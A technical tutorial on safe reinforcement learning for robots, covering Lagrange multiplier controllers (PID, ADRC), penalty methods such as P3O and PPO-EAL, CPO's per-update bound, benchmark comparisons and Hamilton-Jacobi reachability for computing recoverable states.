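In the ordinary case, $\lambda$ peaks at 2.2 around the seventh update, just as the cost drops below 25. That peak is more than four times the value that would hold the cost steady. The cost then stays at zero while $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 per update, and during that time the agent gives up reward without reducing the cost any further. When $\lambda$ falls below 0.5, the cost climbs again, peaking at 45 before $\lambda$ has risen enough to bring it down.

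In control engineering, a controller that responds to the accumulated error is an *integral* controller, and Stooke and colleagues point out that the ordinary multiplier update is exactly that. They observed oscillations or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments of Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Building on an analysis from 1988 by Platt and Barr, they write the two updates in continuous time for a constraint $g(\theta) = 0$ and obtain

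$$\ddot\theta + A\,\dot\theta + \alpha\, g(\theta)\,\nabla g(\theta) = 0,$$

which is the equation of a mass on a spring. The multiplier's step size $\alpha$ sets the stiffness. The matrix $A$, which depends on the curvature of the objective and the constraint, provides the damping, and nothing ensures that there is enough of it.

Existing proofs that the multiplier method converges require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that this slow change allows many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect.

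### Controlling the multiplier: PID and ADRC

Stooke and colleagues replace the integral controller with a PID controller, which adds a *proportional* and a *derivative* term:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\right).$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is its running sum (never below zero), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term raises the multiplier as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the cost falls. In the equation above, it adds $\beta\,\nabla g\,\nabla g^{\top}$ to $A$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the term, which can increase the damping but never reduces it. In the toy calculation, a proportional term of 0.05 brings the cost close to 25 within about 15 updates. The derivative term reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the budget.

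A faster integral controller also stops the oscillations, but it can lower the final reward. Stooke and colleagues saw both effects when they raised $K_I$ from 0.001 to 0.1 on a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons. The penalty jumped between its extremes from one update to the next. With a proportional term and $K_I = 0.001$, the penalty stayed fairly steady and the robot kept learning its task.

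The right gains also depend on the scale of the reward. If all rewards are 10 times larger, the multiplier must be too, and a controller with unchanged gains behaves as if its gains had been divided by 10. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length. With this correction, training on a simple navigation task went almost identically for reward scales of 0.1, 1 and 10.

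Later comparisons found less benefit from PID. Sootla and colleagues saw no significant difference between PID and an ordinary multiplier on TRPO, even after considerable tuning. On a car navigation task, PID had a lower average cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a worse 99th percentile (83 against 64). In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) study multipliers that vary from state to state and write that PID often does no better in practice than the ordinary update.

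*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer controller that changes the budget during training. It uses active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), a technique for systems whose dynamics are unknown or keep changing. The controller sets a temporary budget $r(t)$ that starts at the agent's current cost and tightens smoothly towards $d$. If the cart starts at a steady cost of 60 and the tightening rate is 0.1, the temporary budget is about 51 after 10 units of time, 32 after 30 and 26 after 50. The controller also includes an observer, which estimates how much the cost is changing for reasons other than the multiplier, such as noise or the policy's own learning, and corrects $\lambda$ for it.

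Written out, the update is a PID controller on the gap between the cost and the temporary budget, plus a term for the curvature of the schedule. The observer's gain sets the strength of the terms, and the algorithm estimates from recent costs how large that gain must be. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested it on PPO with five seeds per method and a budget of 25. The table gives the share of training during which the policy was over budget, and the average cost:

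| Multiplier update | Car Push | Racecar Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68%, cost 43 | 81%, cost 54 |
| PID | 62%, cost 34 | 72%, cost 49 |
| ADRC | 42%, cost 29 | 47%, cost 30 |

The standard deviations of the violation rates are between 11 and 25 percentage points, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The order is the same for TRPO, however. Even with ADRC, PPO exceeded its budget for over 40% of training, and its average cost was above 25 on both tasks.

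Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report a reduction in violations of up to 74%. This matches the best of three gain settings on Racecar Goal, which had a violation rate of 20%, against 79% for PID. With the settings in the table, the reduction relative to PID is about a third. In the same gain test, a gain 100 times higher gave a rate of 70%, which undermines the claim that ADRC removes the need for tuning. Much of the benefit comes from the temporary budget. Removing it raised the violation rate on Racecar Goal from 33% to 65%, while removing the observer's gain raised it to 54%. A similar budget schedule is easy to add to an ordinary PID multiplier and seems worth trying first.

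The stability proofs for ADRC apply to a simplified model of how the average cost responds to $\lambda$. They do not bound the cost of any single episode, and the paper doesn't claim they do.

### Penalising only the excess: P3O

Another way to avoid a lagging multiplier is to have no multiplier. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced P3O, which subtracts a penalty only when the policy is over budget:

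$$\max_\theta\ L_R(\theta) - \kappa\,\max\left(0,\ \hat J_C - d + \Delta_C(\theta)\right).$$

$L_R$ is PPO's clipped objective for reward, $\hat J_C$ is the measured cost, and $\Delta_C$ is a clipped estimate of how much the update will change that cost. When the cost is below the budget, the penalty is zero and P3O behaves like plain PPO.

They prove that a finite $\kappa$ is enough for this problem to have the same solution as the constrained one. This works because the penalty has a sharp corner at the budget. Suppose that, for a cart exactly on budget, each further unit of cost would bring in 0.5 units of reward. If $\kappa$ is above 0.5, going over budget adds more penalty than reward, so the best policy stays at 25. A squared penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(\text{excess})^2$ has no corner. Its marginal penalty is $\beta$ times the excess, so the policy goes over budget until that product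 reaches 0.5. The excess is 0.5 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.05 for $\beta = 10$, and no finite $\beta$ brings it to zero.

The theorem doesn't give a value for $\kappa$, because that depends on the right multiplier for the task, which nobody knows in advance. Tomilin and colleagues start $\kappa$ at 0.01, multiply it by 1.1 after each update over budget and by 0.9 otherwise, and cap it at 50. It takes 49 consecutive updates over budget for $\kappa$ to rise from 0.01 to above 1. This brings back the delay that P3O was supposed to avoid, and it departs from the proof, which assumes a fixed $\kappa$.

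### A multiplier plus a penalty: PPO-EAL

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, combine a multiplier with a squared penalty, a construction known as an *augmented Lagrangian*. For constraints $\varphi_i(\pi) = J_{C_i}(\pi) - b_i \le 0$, PPO-EAL maximises

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_i \lambda_i\,\varphi_i(\pi) - \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i \left[\max\left(0,\varphi_i(\pi)\right)\right]^2.$$

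When a constraint is over budget by $\varphi_i$, its effective multiplier is $\lambda_i + \beta\varphi_i$. If the cart has $\lambda = 0.5$, an excess of 35 and $\beta = 0.01$, the effective multiplier is 0.85 even before $\lambda$ rises. As the excess disappears, so does the extra 0.35, and $\lambda$ alone keeps the policy at the budget. An augmented Lagrangian therefore avoids the permanent excess that a purely squared penalty leaves.

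A second version, PPO-EAL-m, adds $k_d$ times the latest change in cost to each multiplier update. Ding and colleagues call this term momentum. Over many updates, the changes add up to the total change in cost, so the term works much like the proportional part of a PID controller.

The first of the paper's two theorems concerns exactness. It assumes that reward and cost are smooth functions of the policy with gradients that do not change too abruptly, that some policy meets all the constraints, and that the policies stay within a bounded set. It states that for a large enough finite $\beta$ and multipliers near their optimal values, a feasible policy at which $L$ is stationary satisfies the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. This cannot be quite right as stated. If the optimal multiplier is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.6, the best policy for $L$ is slightly under budget. That policy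 is feasible and $L$ is stationary there, but the agent could still earn more reward without violating a constraint. The theorem also needs to require that the cost equal the budget for every constraint with a positive multiplier.

The second theorem, on convergence, does assume this. It requires step sizes that shrink over time (the multiplier's faster), unbiased gradient estimates with limited noise, bounded errors from PPO's clipping, and projections that keep the policy and multipliers in bounded sets. It also assumes that wherever the idealised training process settles, the policy is feasible and stationary. Training then ends near such a point, at a distance that depends on PPO's approximation errors. Because the theorem assumes much of its conclusion, it is weak evidence that a real run will end within its budget.

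The code also differs from the theory. In the published update rule, the squared term contains the clipped estimate of how much the update changes cost, but omits the budget. The theorem requires only that $\beta$ be large enough, but in the experiments $\beta$ was equal to the multiplier's small step size. Multiplying $\beta$ by 10 or 20 caused no failures, while factors of 50 and 100 led to violations.

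The most demanding simulation was a walking task for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, with limits on joint position, speed and torque. Each cost is the share of measurements beyond a limit. These are averages over the last 100 training iterations:

| Method | Position (budget 1%) | Speed (budget 0.1%) | Torque (budget 0.005%) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.19 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.07 |
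| P3O | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.65 |
| PPO-EAL | 0.72% | 0.094% | 0.0042% | 27.54 |
| PPO-EAL-m | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.59 |

PPO-Lagrangian already meets all three budgets here, and PPO-EAL-m earns about 2% more reward than PPO-Lagrangian. P3O slightly exceeds the speed budget and loses the most reward.

The PPO-EAL rows come from a single lucky random seed. Ding and colleagues also trained with five seeds. Without the momentum term, only that seed clearly met all the budgets, one was borderline and three failed, with an average torque rate of 0.0084%. With momentum, two runs passed, one was borderline and two failed. The average over those five was within all three budgets, at a reward of 27.52 ± 0.11, but an engineer deploys a single policy, which could still exceed a budget. The paper reports no such test for PPO-Lagrangian, so it can't show that PPO-EAL is more reliable.

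On a simulated arm that reaches for targets, the gap in reward was much larger, with 33.7 for PPO-EAL-m and 18.7 for PPO-Lagrangian. But plain PPO reached only 18.5 and P3O reached 33.3, so the difference may have more to do with how well those runs trained than with the constraints.

In the last test, a real robot arm had to push a gear onto a shaft and turn it until the teeth engaged, using a policy trained only in simulation. Training penalised contact forces above 15 newtons and allowed them in at most 0.2% of measurements. In 20 trials each, PPO-EAL succeeded 80% of the time and plain PPO 30%. When the shaft was outside the area covered in training, PPO failed every time, while PPO-EAL still succeeded in about 80% of trials.

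In the successful trials, the average peak force was 53 newtons for PPO, 29 for PPO-EAL and 22 for PPO-EAL-m. Gentler contact seems to have made the robot better at the job, but even the best version peaked well above 15 newtons. Plain PPO was the only other method tested on the robot, so PPO-Lagrangian might have done equally well. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that a CMDP gives only soft constraints, and they plan to add a safety layer.

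### What CPO guarantees per update

None of the methods above limits how far a single update can take the policy over budget. CPO, from 2017, does have such a bound. The proof by Achiam and colleagues starts from an identity for the change in cost between an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$:

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right].$$

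Here $d^{\pi'}$ gives the share of discounted time that the new policy spends in each state. Nobody can sample from it before running the new policy, so CPO uses the old policy's states instead. The rest of the proof bounds the resulting error:

1. The error is at most $\frac{\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}$ times the total difference between the two state distributions. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest size, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage.
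2. That difference is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$ times the average *total variation* between the policies, which is half the summed difference in their action probabilities. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears a second time because one changed action can alter all the states that follow.
3. CPO restricts each update to a trust region, in which the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between policies, is at most $\delta$. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation is then at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$.

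CPO chooses the update so that its estimate of the new cost is within the budget. Adding the worst-case error gives

$$J_C(\pi') \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 1$, the last term is $0.1414 \times 0.99 / 0.0001 \approx 1{,}400$. But if each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed $1/(1-0.99) = 100$, so the guarantee rules out no policy. Limiting the excess to 1 would require a $\delta$ of about $5\times10^{-9}$, two million times smaller, and training would make almost no progress.

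CPO kept to the cost limit much better in practice than its bound guarantees. In tests by Achiam and colleagues, its cost followed the limit closely on simple tasks. The cost of a multiplier method with the same trust region drifted above and below the limit, and spiked when a four-legged robot learned to run. CPO avoids the lag in adjusting the multiplier by recalculating it from scratch at every update. Starting the ordinary multiplier at 1,000 also prevented violations, but could greatly reduce reward.

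For extra protection, Achiam and colleagues increased the cost by a learned estimate of the probability that the agent would soon become unsafe. This addition made up for almost all of CPO's remaining error and gave the agent a warning before it entered the hazard.

CPO lost its advantage over multiplier methods in a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, cited by Stooke and colleagues, in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better without its second-order calculations. Research on trust regions continues, and *CSPO* describes C-TRPO, a 2025 method that builds the constraint into the distance that defines the trust region. PPO-Lagrangian lacks even CPO's loose bound, because PPO's clipping does not enforce a limit on the divergence.

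### How the methods compare

The broadest recent comparison is CRAX, from June 2026, whose eight tasks at three levels of difficulty make 24 settings. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds. They included two methods that have not come up so far:

- FOCOPS works out the ideal new policy within a trust region, weighing reward against cost with a multiplier, and then moves the network towards it with ordinary gradient steps.
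- CRPO has no multiplier. If the measured cost is within the budget, it takes a step to raise reward, and otherwise it takes a step to lower cost.

A method "wins" a setting if it has the highest reward among the safe methods, those with an average cost below 25. The middle column is a count from the published costs that allows a 10% excess:

| Method | Safe settings (of 24) | Cost at most 27.5 | Wins |
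|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 (96%) | 24 | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 20 (83%) | 23 | 6 |
| PPO with PID | 19 (79%) | 24 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 (71%) | 22 | 8 |
| CRPO | 14 (58%) | 21 | 3 |
| PPO with fixed penalty | 12 (50%) | 12 | 1 |
| Sauté PPO | 6 (25%) | 6 | 1 |
| Plain PPO | 3 (12%) | 3 | 2 |

P3O gave up little safety for its reward. In the seven settings where it failed, its costs were between 25.2 and 29.0, whereas the fixed penalty's failures went up to 418. Most of the differences among the top five methods disappear if slightly higher costs are allowed, and an engineer could probably get the same effect by training with a budget of 22. The strict threshold also decides some wins. On the easiest navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian won with a reward of 34.3 at a cost of 24.9, although FOCOPS earned 37.2 at a cost of 25.1.

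A safe policy can still be of little use. On the hardest version of a walking task that requires a six-legged robot to keep several of its feet off the ground, P3O had the highest reward of the safe methods, at only 0.1. The others scored about zero. Plain PPO scored 15.6 but went far over the cost budget.

The type of task matters more than the overall ranking. On the easiest block-pushing task, FOCOPS earned a reward of 64.3, compared with 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian, and matched plain PPO's reward at about a ninth of its cost. On a walking task with hazards along the path, however, FOCOPS earned 877 and PPO-Lagrangian 8,974. FOCOPS is a good first choice for a wheeled robot among obstacles, but it looks like a poor one for a legged robot.

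A single setting of PPO itself can overturn the ranking. CRAX uses a clip value of 0.3. In a separate sweep on the easiest block-pushing task, with 300 million steps and three seeds, lower values gave these rewards:

| Clip value | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO with PID | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 82.1 |

The costs stayed between 24.6 and 25.9. FOCOPS, which doesn't use the clip, had a reward of 50.3 in the same sweep, so all three PPO methods outperform it when the clip is 0.1. Raising the entropy coefficient, which weights a bonus for keeping the policy random, from 0.005 to 0.02 had a similar effect. But changing PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier step from 3 to 10 or 30 only varied its reward on this task between 24 and 39, so it makes sense to tune PPO's own settings before trying a more elaborate multiplier.

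Tomilin and colleagues also measured how many seeds a fair comparison needs. They trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final scores. The interval's half-width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank slowly after that. With ten seeds, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest.

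Three seeds can also agree by chance. On block pushing and on a task with a reaching arm, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. On the arm task, with identical settings and 500 million steps, PPO-Lagrangian's reward was 56.8 over three seeds in one sweep and 100.2 over ten in the main comparison. The effect of the clip value on that task, from 38 to 109, could therefore be partly luck. The effect on block pushing is more credible, since the results at 0.3 were similar in all the experiments (25.3, 32.1 and 26.6). Five seeds seem a sensible minimum for choosing between methods, with more if the runs disagree.

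### Symptoms of a failing run

The reward curve alone rarely shows what has gone wrong, so it helps to plot the measured cost, $\lambda$ and the cost critic's error as well.

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost stays over budget while $\lambda$ climbs slowly | Multiplier step too small for the scale of the reward, or in the wrong units | Raise the step, or rescale the gradients |
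| Cost and $\lambda$ swing, and $\lambda$ peaks as cost falls through the budget | Lag of an integral controller | Add a proportional term |
| Cost near zero, little reward, $\lambda$ high and slowly falling | Overshoot after a long period over budget | Tighten the budget gradually, or cap the running sum |
| $\lambda$ jumps between extremes and reward stalls | Step too large, or too few episodes per cost estimate | Lower the step, smooth the cost, enlarge the batch |
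| $\lambda$ keeps rising but cost no longer falls | Budget out of reach, or costs so rare that the cost critic predicts a constant | Train on cost alone to find the lowest reachable value; use a graded cost |
| $\lambda$ stays at zero | Budget not binding, or cost signal missing | Check the cost of plain PPO |
| Reported cost on budget, but far more unsafe steps than intended | Discounted cost compared with an undiscounted budget | Use undiscounted episode cost in the multiplier update |
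| Low reward although cost is on budget | PPO's own settings | Lower the clip value, raise the entropy coefficient |
| Some seeds pass and others fail | Luck in training | Train more seeds and test each policy separately |

If the budget is zero, a multiplier that only rises is expected behaviour. In that case, a method built for zero budgets, such as SB-TRPO, is a better choice than more tuning.

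## Computing which states can still be saved

If the cart coasts for one step at 4 metres and 4 m/s, the cost signal stays at zero until the cart hits the wall fourteen steps later. The safety value turns positive straight away, because it depends on the best that any policy can still do. For a system without randomness, it is

$$V(s) = \min_\pi\ \max_{t \ge 0}\ h(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s,$$

and the recoverable set is $\{s : V(s) \le 0\}$. The minimum is over all policies. For one fixed policy $\pi$ there is nothing to minimise, and the result is $V^\pi(s)$, which is never lower than $V(s)$.

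The safest policy for the cart is full braking, which stops it from speed $v$ within $v^2/(2 \cdot 2)$ metres. Its safety value is therefore

$$V(x, v) = \frac{v^2}{4} - x,$$

and a state is recoverable if $v^2/4 \le x$. The cart needs 1 metre at 2 m/s, 4 metres at 4 m/s and 9 metres at 6 m/s. At 4 m/s the value is −2 at 6 metres and +1 at 3 metres.

Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* that every level of the value at or below zero also gives a set the system can stay inside. An engineer who wants a half-metre margin can require $V \le -0.5$, and full braking still keeps the cart within that limit.

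With several hazards, $h$ is the largest of their margins. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines two margins, a car's overlap with an obstacle and its closeness to a skid, because a swerve that misses the obstacle can still spin the car. The paper uses a smooth approximation that is always slightly above the true maximum, which makes it conservative.

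### Working backwards from the hazard

Most systems have no stopping-distance formula. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the safety value by starting at the hazard and working backwards in time. With no steps left to look ahead, the value is just the present margin, $V_0 = h$. Each pass then extends the horizon by one step:

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V_k(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. The states with $V_k > 0$ are those from which the system must enter the hazard within $k$ steps. Together they form the *backward reachable tube*. For the cart at 4 m/s, the distance needed to stay outside the tube grows like this:

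| Steps looked ahead | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance needed (m) | 0 | 1.75 | 3.00 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The cart has stopped after 20 steps, so a longer horizon does not change the tube, and the states outside it form the recoverable set at this speed.

In continuous time, with dynamics $\dot s = f(s,a)$, the same recursion becomes the *Hamilton–Jacobi variational inequality*:

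$$0 = \max\left\{h(s) - V,\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min_a \nabla V \cdot f(s,a)\right\}.$$

Either the present margin is the worst one, or the value stays constant along the best trajectory. The cart's formula satisfies this condition. Its value has slope $-1$ in $x$ and $v/2$ in $v$, while $x$ changes at rate $-v$ and $v$ at rate $a$, so the value changes at rate $v + va/2$. This rate is zero under full braking. When the cart coasts at 4 m/s, the rate is 4 per second, or 0.4 per step, so one coasting step from the boundary leaves the cart 0.4 metres short of the distance it needs to stop. A safety layer can therefore also use the value at run time to find the safest action in each state.

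### A game against the worst disturbance

Real systems also face wind, slopes and worn parts. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability represents these as a disturbance $d$ with known bounds and treats the problem as a game in which the controller minimises the value and the disturbance maximises it, so $\min_a V(s')$ becomes $\min_a \max_d V(s')$. If a slope can accelerate the cart towards the wall by up to 0.5 m/s², full braking slows it by only 1.5 m/s² in the worst case. The recoverable set shrinks to $v^2/3 \le x$, so a cart moving at 4 m/s must be at least 5.3 metres from the wall.

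Whether a state can be saved depends on what the controller and the disturbance each know about the other's actions. Jiang and colleagues define a state as lost if some disturbance sequence defeats every control sequence, and as safe if some control sequence works against every disturbance. They call these two sets complements, but the state of a drone entering a narrow gap may belong to neither if the drone can correct for a gust from either side but no correction fixed in advance works for both. The standard game removes this ambiguity with *non-anticipative* strategies, in which the disturbance can depend on the controller's actions so far but not on later ones. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses these strategies.

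The result depends heavily on the bound set for the push. If the designer allows a push of 2 m/s², it cancels the brakes completely and no moving cart is recoverable at any distance. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that planning for the worst case can be too conservative. Herbert and colleagues started with an assumed bound and updated it using a statistical model fitted to measurements of simulated wind. The updated bound is more realistic, but the guarantee holds only with high probability.

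If the disturbance is random, a designer can compute the lowest achievable probability of ever entering the hazard. Ganai and colleagues give the recursion

$$\phi(s) = \max\left\{\mathbb{1}[h(s) > 0],\ \min_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(s')\right]\right\},$$

in which the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 inside the hazard and 0 outside. A state with $\phi = 0.01$ has a 1% chance of ending in the hazard even under the best policy, which fits a limit on the probability of entry.

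### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

The classical solver stores the value at every point of a grid over the state space. With 50 points per dimension, the cart's two dimensions need 2,500 points, and six dimensions need 15.6 billion. At four bytes per point, the six-dimensional grid takes up about 62 gigabytes, and a seventh dimension raises this to 3 terabytes. According to Ganai and colleagues, practical uses of the grid method had reached at most six dimensions by 2024.

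Herbert and colleagues modeled a quadcopter near hover in ten dimensions. The full grid would have had about $10^{17}$ points, and at their estimate of a millisecond per point, the calculation would have taken around three million years. They split the model into two four-dimensional parts and one two-dimensional part. Each of the larger parts then took about 1.6 hours on a 2015 laptop. They reduced the time further by solving on a coarse grid first and by starting each new calculation from the previous solution. When the estimated wind changed, they could update the whole set in about two minutes.

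Splitting the system into parts gives exact results only if the parts do not affect each other, or do so in restricted ways. Herbert and colleagues had to assume small tilt angles to meet this condition. A humanoid robot whose balance depends on all its joints at once cannot be split this way.

### Enclosing every state the model can reach

Set-based methods work forwards from a set of possible present states. Given a plan, they compute a set guaranteed to contain every state the model could reach under that plan. If this set never overlaps the hazard, the plan is safe for every state in the initial set.

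The simplest enclosure is a box, with a lower and an upper bound for each variable. Suppose the cart's sensors place it between 5.9 and 6.1 metres from the wall, at 3.9 to 4.1 m/s. The plan is to brake fully, but the brakes may deliver anything from 1.5 to 2 m/s². After one step of 0.1 s:

- The smallest distance is $5.9 - 0.41 + 0.0075 = 5.4975$ metres, and the largest is $6.1 - 0.39 + 0.01 = 5.72$ metres.
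- The lowest speed is $3.9 - 0.2 = 3.7$ m/s, and the highest is $4.1 - 0.15 = 3.95$ m/s.

The software repeats this step from each new box until every possible cart has stopped. The worst corner of the box, with the smallest distance and the highest speed, represents a cart whose brakes are weak throughout. That cart stops after 5.6 metres, about 0.3 metres from the wall, so braking now is safe for every cart in the original box.

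Boxes work well for the cart because that worst corner is a state the cart can reach. In other systems, they can grow much larger than the true set. If each step rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the upright box around the result is about 1.41 times as wide. After eight steps, the true set is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

A *zonotope* avoids this. It consists of a centre $c$ and a list of directions $g_i$, called generators, and contains every point $c + \sum_i \beta_i g_i$ with each $\beta_i$ between −1 and 1. A linear step moves the centre and each generator separately, with no loss. After one step, the cart's set has its centre at $(5.609, 3.825)$ and the generators $(0.1, 0)$, $(-0.01, 0.1)$ and $(-0.00125, 0.025)$, which come from the uncertainty about position, speed and brakes respectively. The second generator also shows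 that a cart that started faster is now slightly nearer the wall, which a box cannot express.

The computation these methods need grows far more slowly with the number of dimensions than a grid's does, so they can handle much larger models. For nonlinear dynamics, the software uses a linear approximation and enlarges the set to cover the approximation error. However, set-based methods examine one plan at a time. If the enclosure touches the wall, the state may still be recoverable, because the enclosure may be too loose or another plan might save the cart. If a braking plan provably ends at a standstill outside the hazard, the state is recoverable, which makes set-based methods attractive for checking actions at run time.

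### Learning the safety value, and why it needs a trick

Learning needs neither a grid nor an explicit model. If the horizon is long enough that the value stops changing, the backward recursion becomes the *safety Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\}.$$

A network can learn $V$ much as PPO's critic learns future reward, by moving each prediction towards a target calculated from the next state.

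Reward critics rely on the update being a *contraction*, which means that each round of updates shrinks the largest gap between any two candidate value functions by a fixed factor below 1. A contraction has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting point.

The safety Bellman equation lacks this property. Suppose that $h$ never exceeds 1 and that a badly initialised critic predicts 7 in every state. The next state also has a value of 7, so the target is $\max\{h(s), 7\} = 7$ and the critic satisfies the equation exactly. A critic that predicts 8 everywhere also satisfies it, so repeated updates never shrink the gap between the two. Starting from $V = h$ avoids the problem in exact calculations, but a neural network's predictions can drift upwards at any time during training, and the equation does not correct them.

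False solutions can also be too optimistic when the agent has to reach a target as well as avoid a hazard. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2024) shows with a one-dimensional example that the undiscounted equation for such tasks has several solutions, some of which give the wrong set of states. These solutions may include a state from which the agent can stay safe but never reach the target, because the state's value depends on the next state's value, which is wrong in the same way.

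Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, restored the contraction with a discount:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left\{h(s),\ \min_a V(s')\right\}.$$

The discount can be read as a probability $1-\gamma$ that the episode ends at each step, in which case only the present margin counts. The next state's value is weighted by at most $\gamma$, so each update multiplies the gap between any two value functions by at most $\gamma$. Ganai and colleagues report that the method worked on a simulated running robot with 18 state dimensions, three times the practical limit for grids.

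### What the discount gets wrong

Averaging in the present margin makes lost states look better than they are. Take a trajectory with $h = -1$ until an unavoidable violation of $+1$ in $k$ steps. The true safety value is $+1$ all the way along. One step before the violation, the discounted value is $-(1-\gamma) + \gamma = -1 + 2\gamma$. Each further step back multiplies the distance from −1 by $\gamma$ again, so

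$$V_k = -1 + 2\gamma^k.$$

The discounted value is below zero when $\gamma^k$ is less than a half. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the state counts as safe when it is 69 or more steps away, and at $\gamma = 0.9$, when it is 7 or more steps away. The error is always in this direction because the discounted value can never exceed the true one.

The cart's margin changes gradually, which makes the error smaller. If the simulator lets the cart roll on into the wall, full braking from 4 m/s gives the boundaries in the last column:

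| $\gamma$ | ±1 example counts as safe from | Distance the cart seems to need at 4 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 steps | 2.10 m |
| 0.99 | 69 steps | 3.73 m |
| 0.999 | 693 steps | 3.97 m |
| 1 | never | 4.00 m |

At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cart at 3.8 metres and 4 m/s has a discounted value of about −0.07, although it is certain to hit the wall. Discounting causes much less error when the margin rises steadily on the way to the hazard than when it stays flat and then jumps, which is a good reason to use a real distance as the margin where possible.

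Raising $\gamma$ reduces the error but slows learning by as much. Each round of exact updates multiplies what remains of the critic's initial error by $\gamma$, so halving that error takes 7 rounds at 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999, the same numbers as in the table. The usual compromise is to start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it during training.

### λ-Reachability: looking many steps ahead

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, control stability and accuracy with two separate settings. Their $\lambda$ sets how far ahead each training target looks and has nothing to do with the Lagrange multiplier. The method builds a target in four steps:

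1. Pick a state on a recorded trajectory and draw a random number of steps $n$, with an average of $1/(1-\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 0.99$ this is 100 steps.
2. Find the worst margin observed over those $n$ steps.
3. With probability $\delta^n$, also consider the critic's prediction for the state at the end of them. Otherwise, ignore that prediction.
4. Use the worse of these numbers as the target.

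Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever $\delta$ is below 1, with a factor equal to the average of $\delta^n$, which works out as $\delta(1-\lambda)/(1-\lambda\delta)$. They also prove that the solution approaches the true safety value as $\lambda$ goes to 1, whatever the value of $\delta$. Applied to the ±1 example, their equation gives:

| Method | Contraction factor | Counts as safe from |
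|---|---|---|
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.99 | 69 steps |
| $\lambda = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.99$ | 0.50 | 167 steps |
| $\lambda = 0.999$, $\delta = 0.99$ | 0.09 | about 800 steps |

A higher $\lambda$ thus improves both accuracy and stability, but the method needs long recorded trajectories, and the future must be predictable from the present state.

The experiments used the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 37 degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues first trained a walking policy and recorded it while random disturbances pushed the robot towards a fall or a collision. They then trained critics on these recordings for 2,000 steps. The table gives the share of states that led to a violation but that the critic rated as safe. "Supervised" is a critic trained directly on the worst margin that later occurred in each recording.

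| Task | Discounted, one step | λ-Reachability (0.99) | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 49.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 59.7% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 60.5% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Flat ground, real robot | 45.2% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 72.2% | 30.5% | 23.2% |

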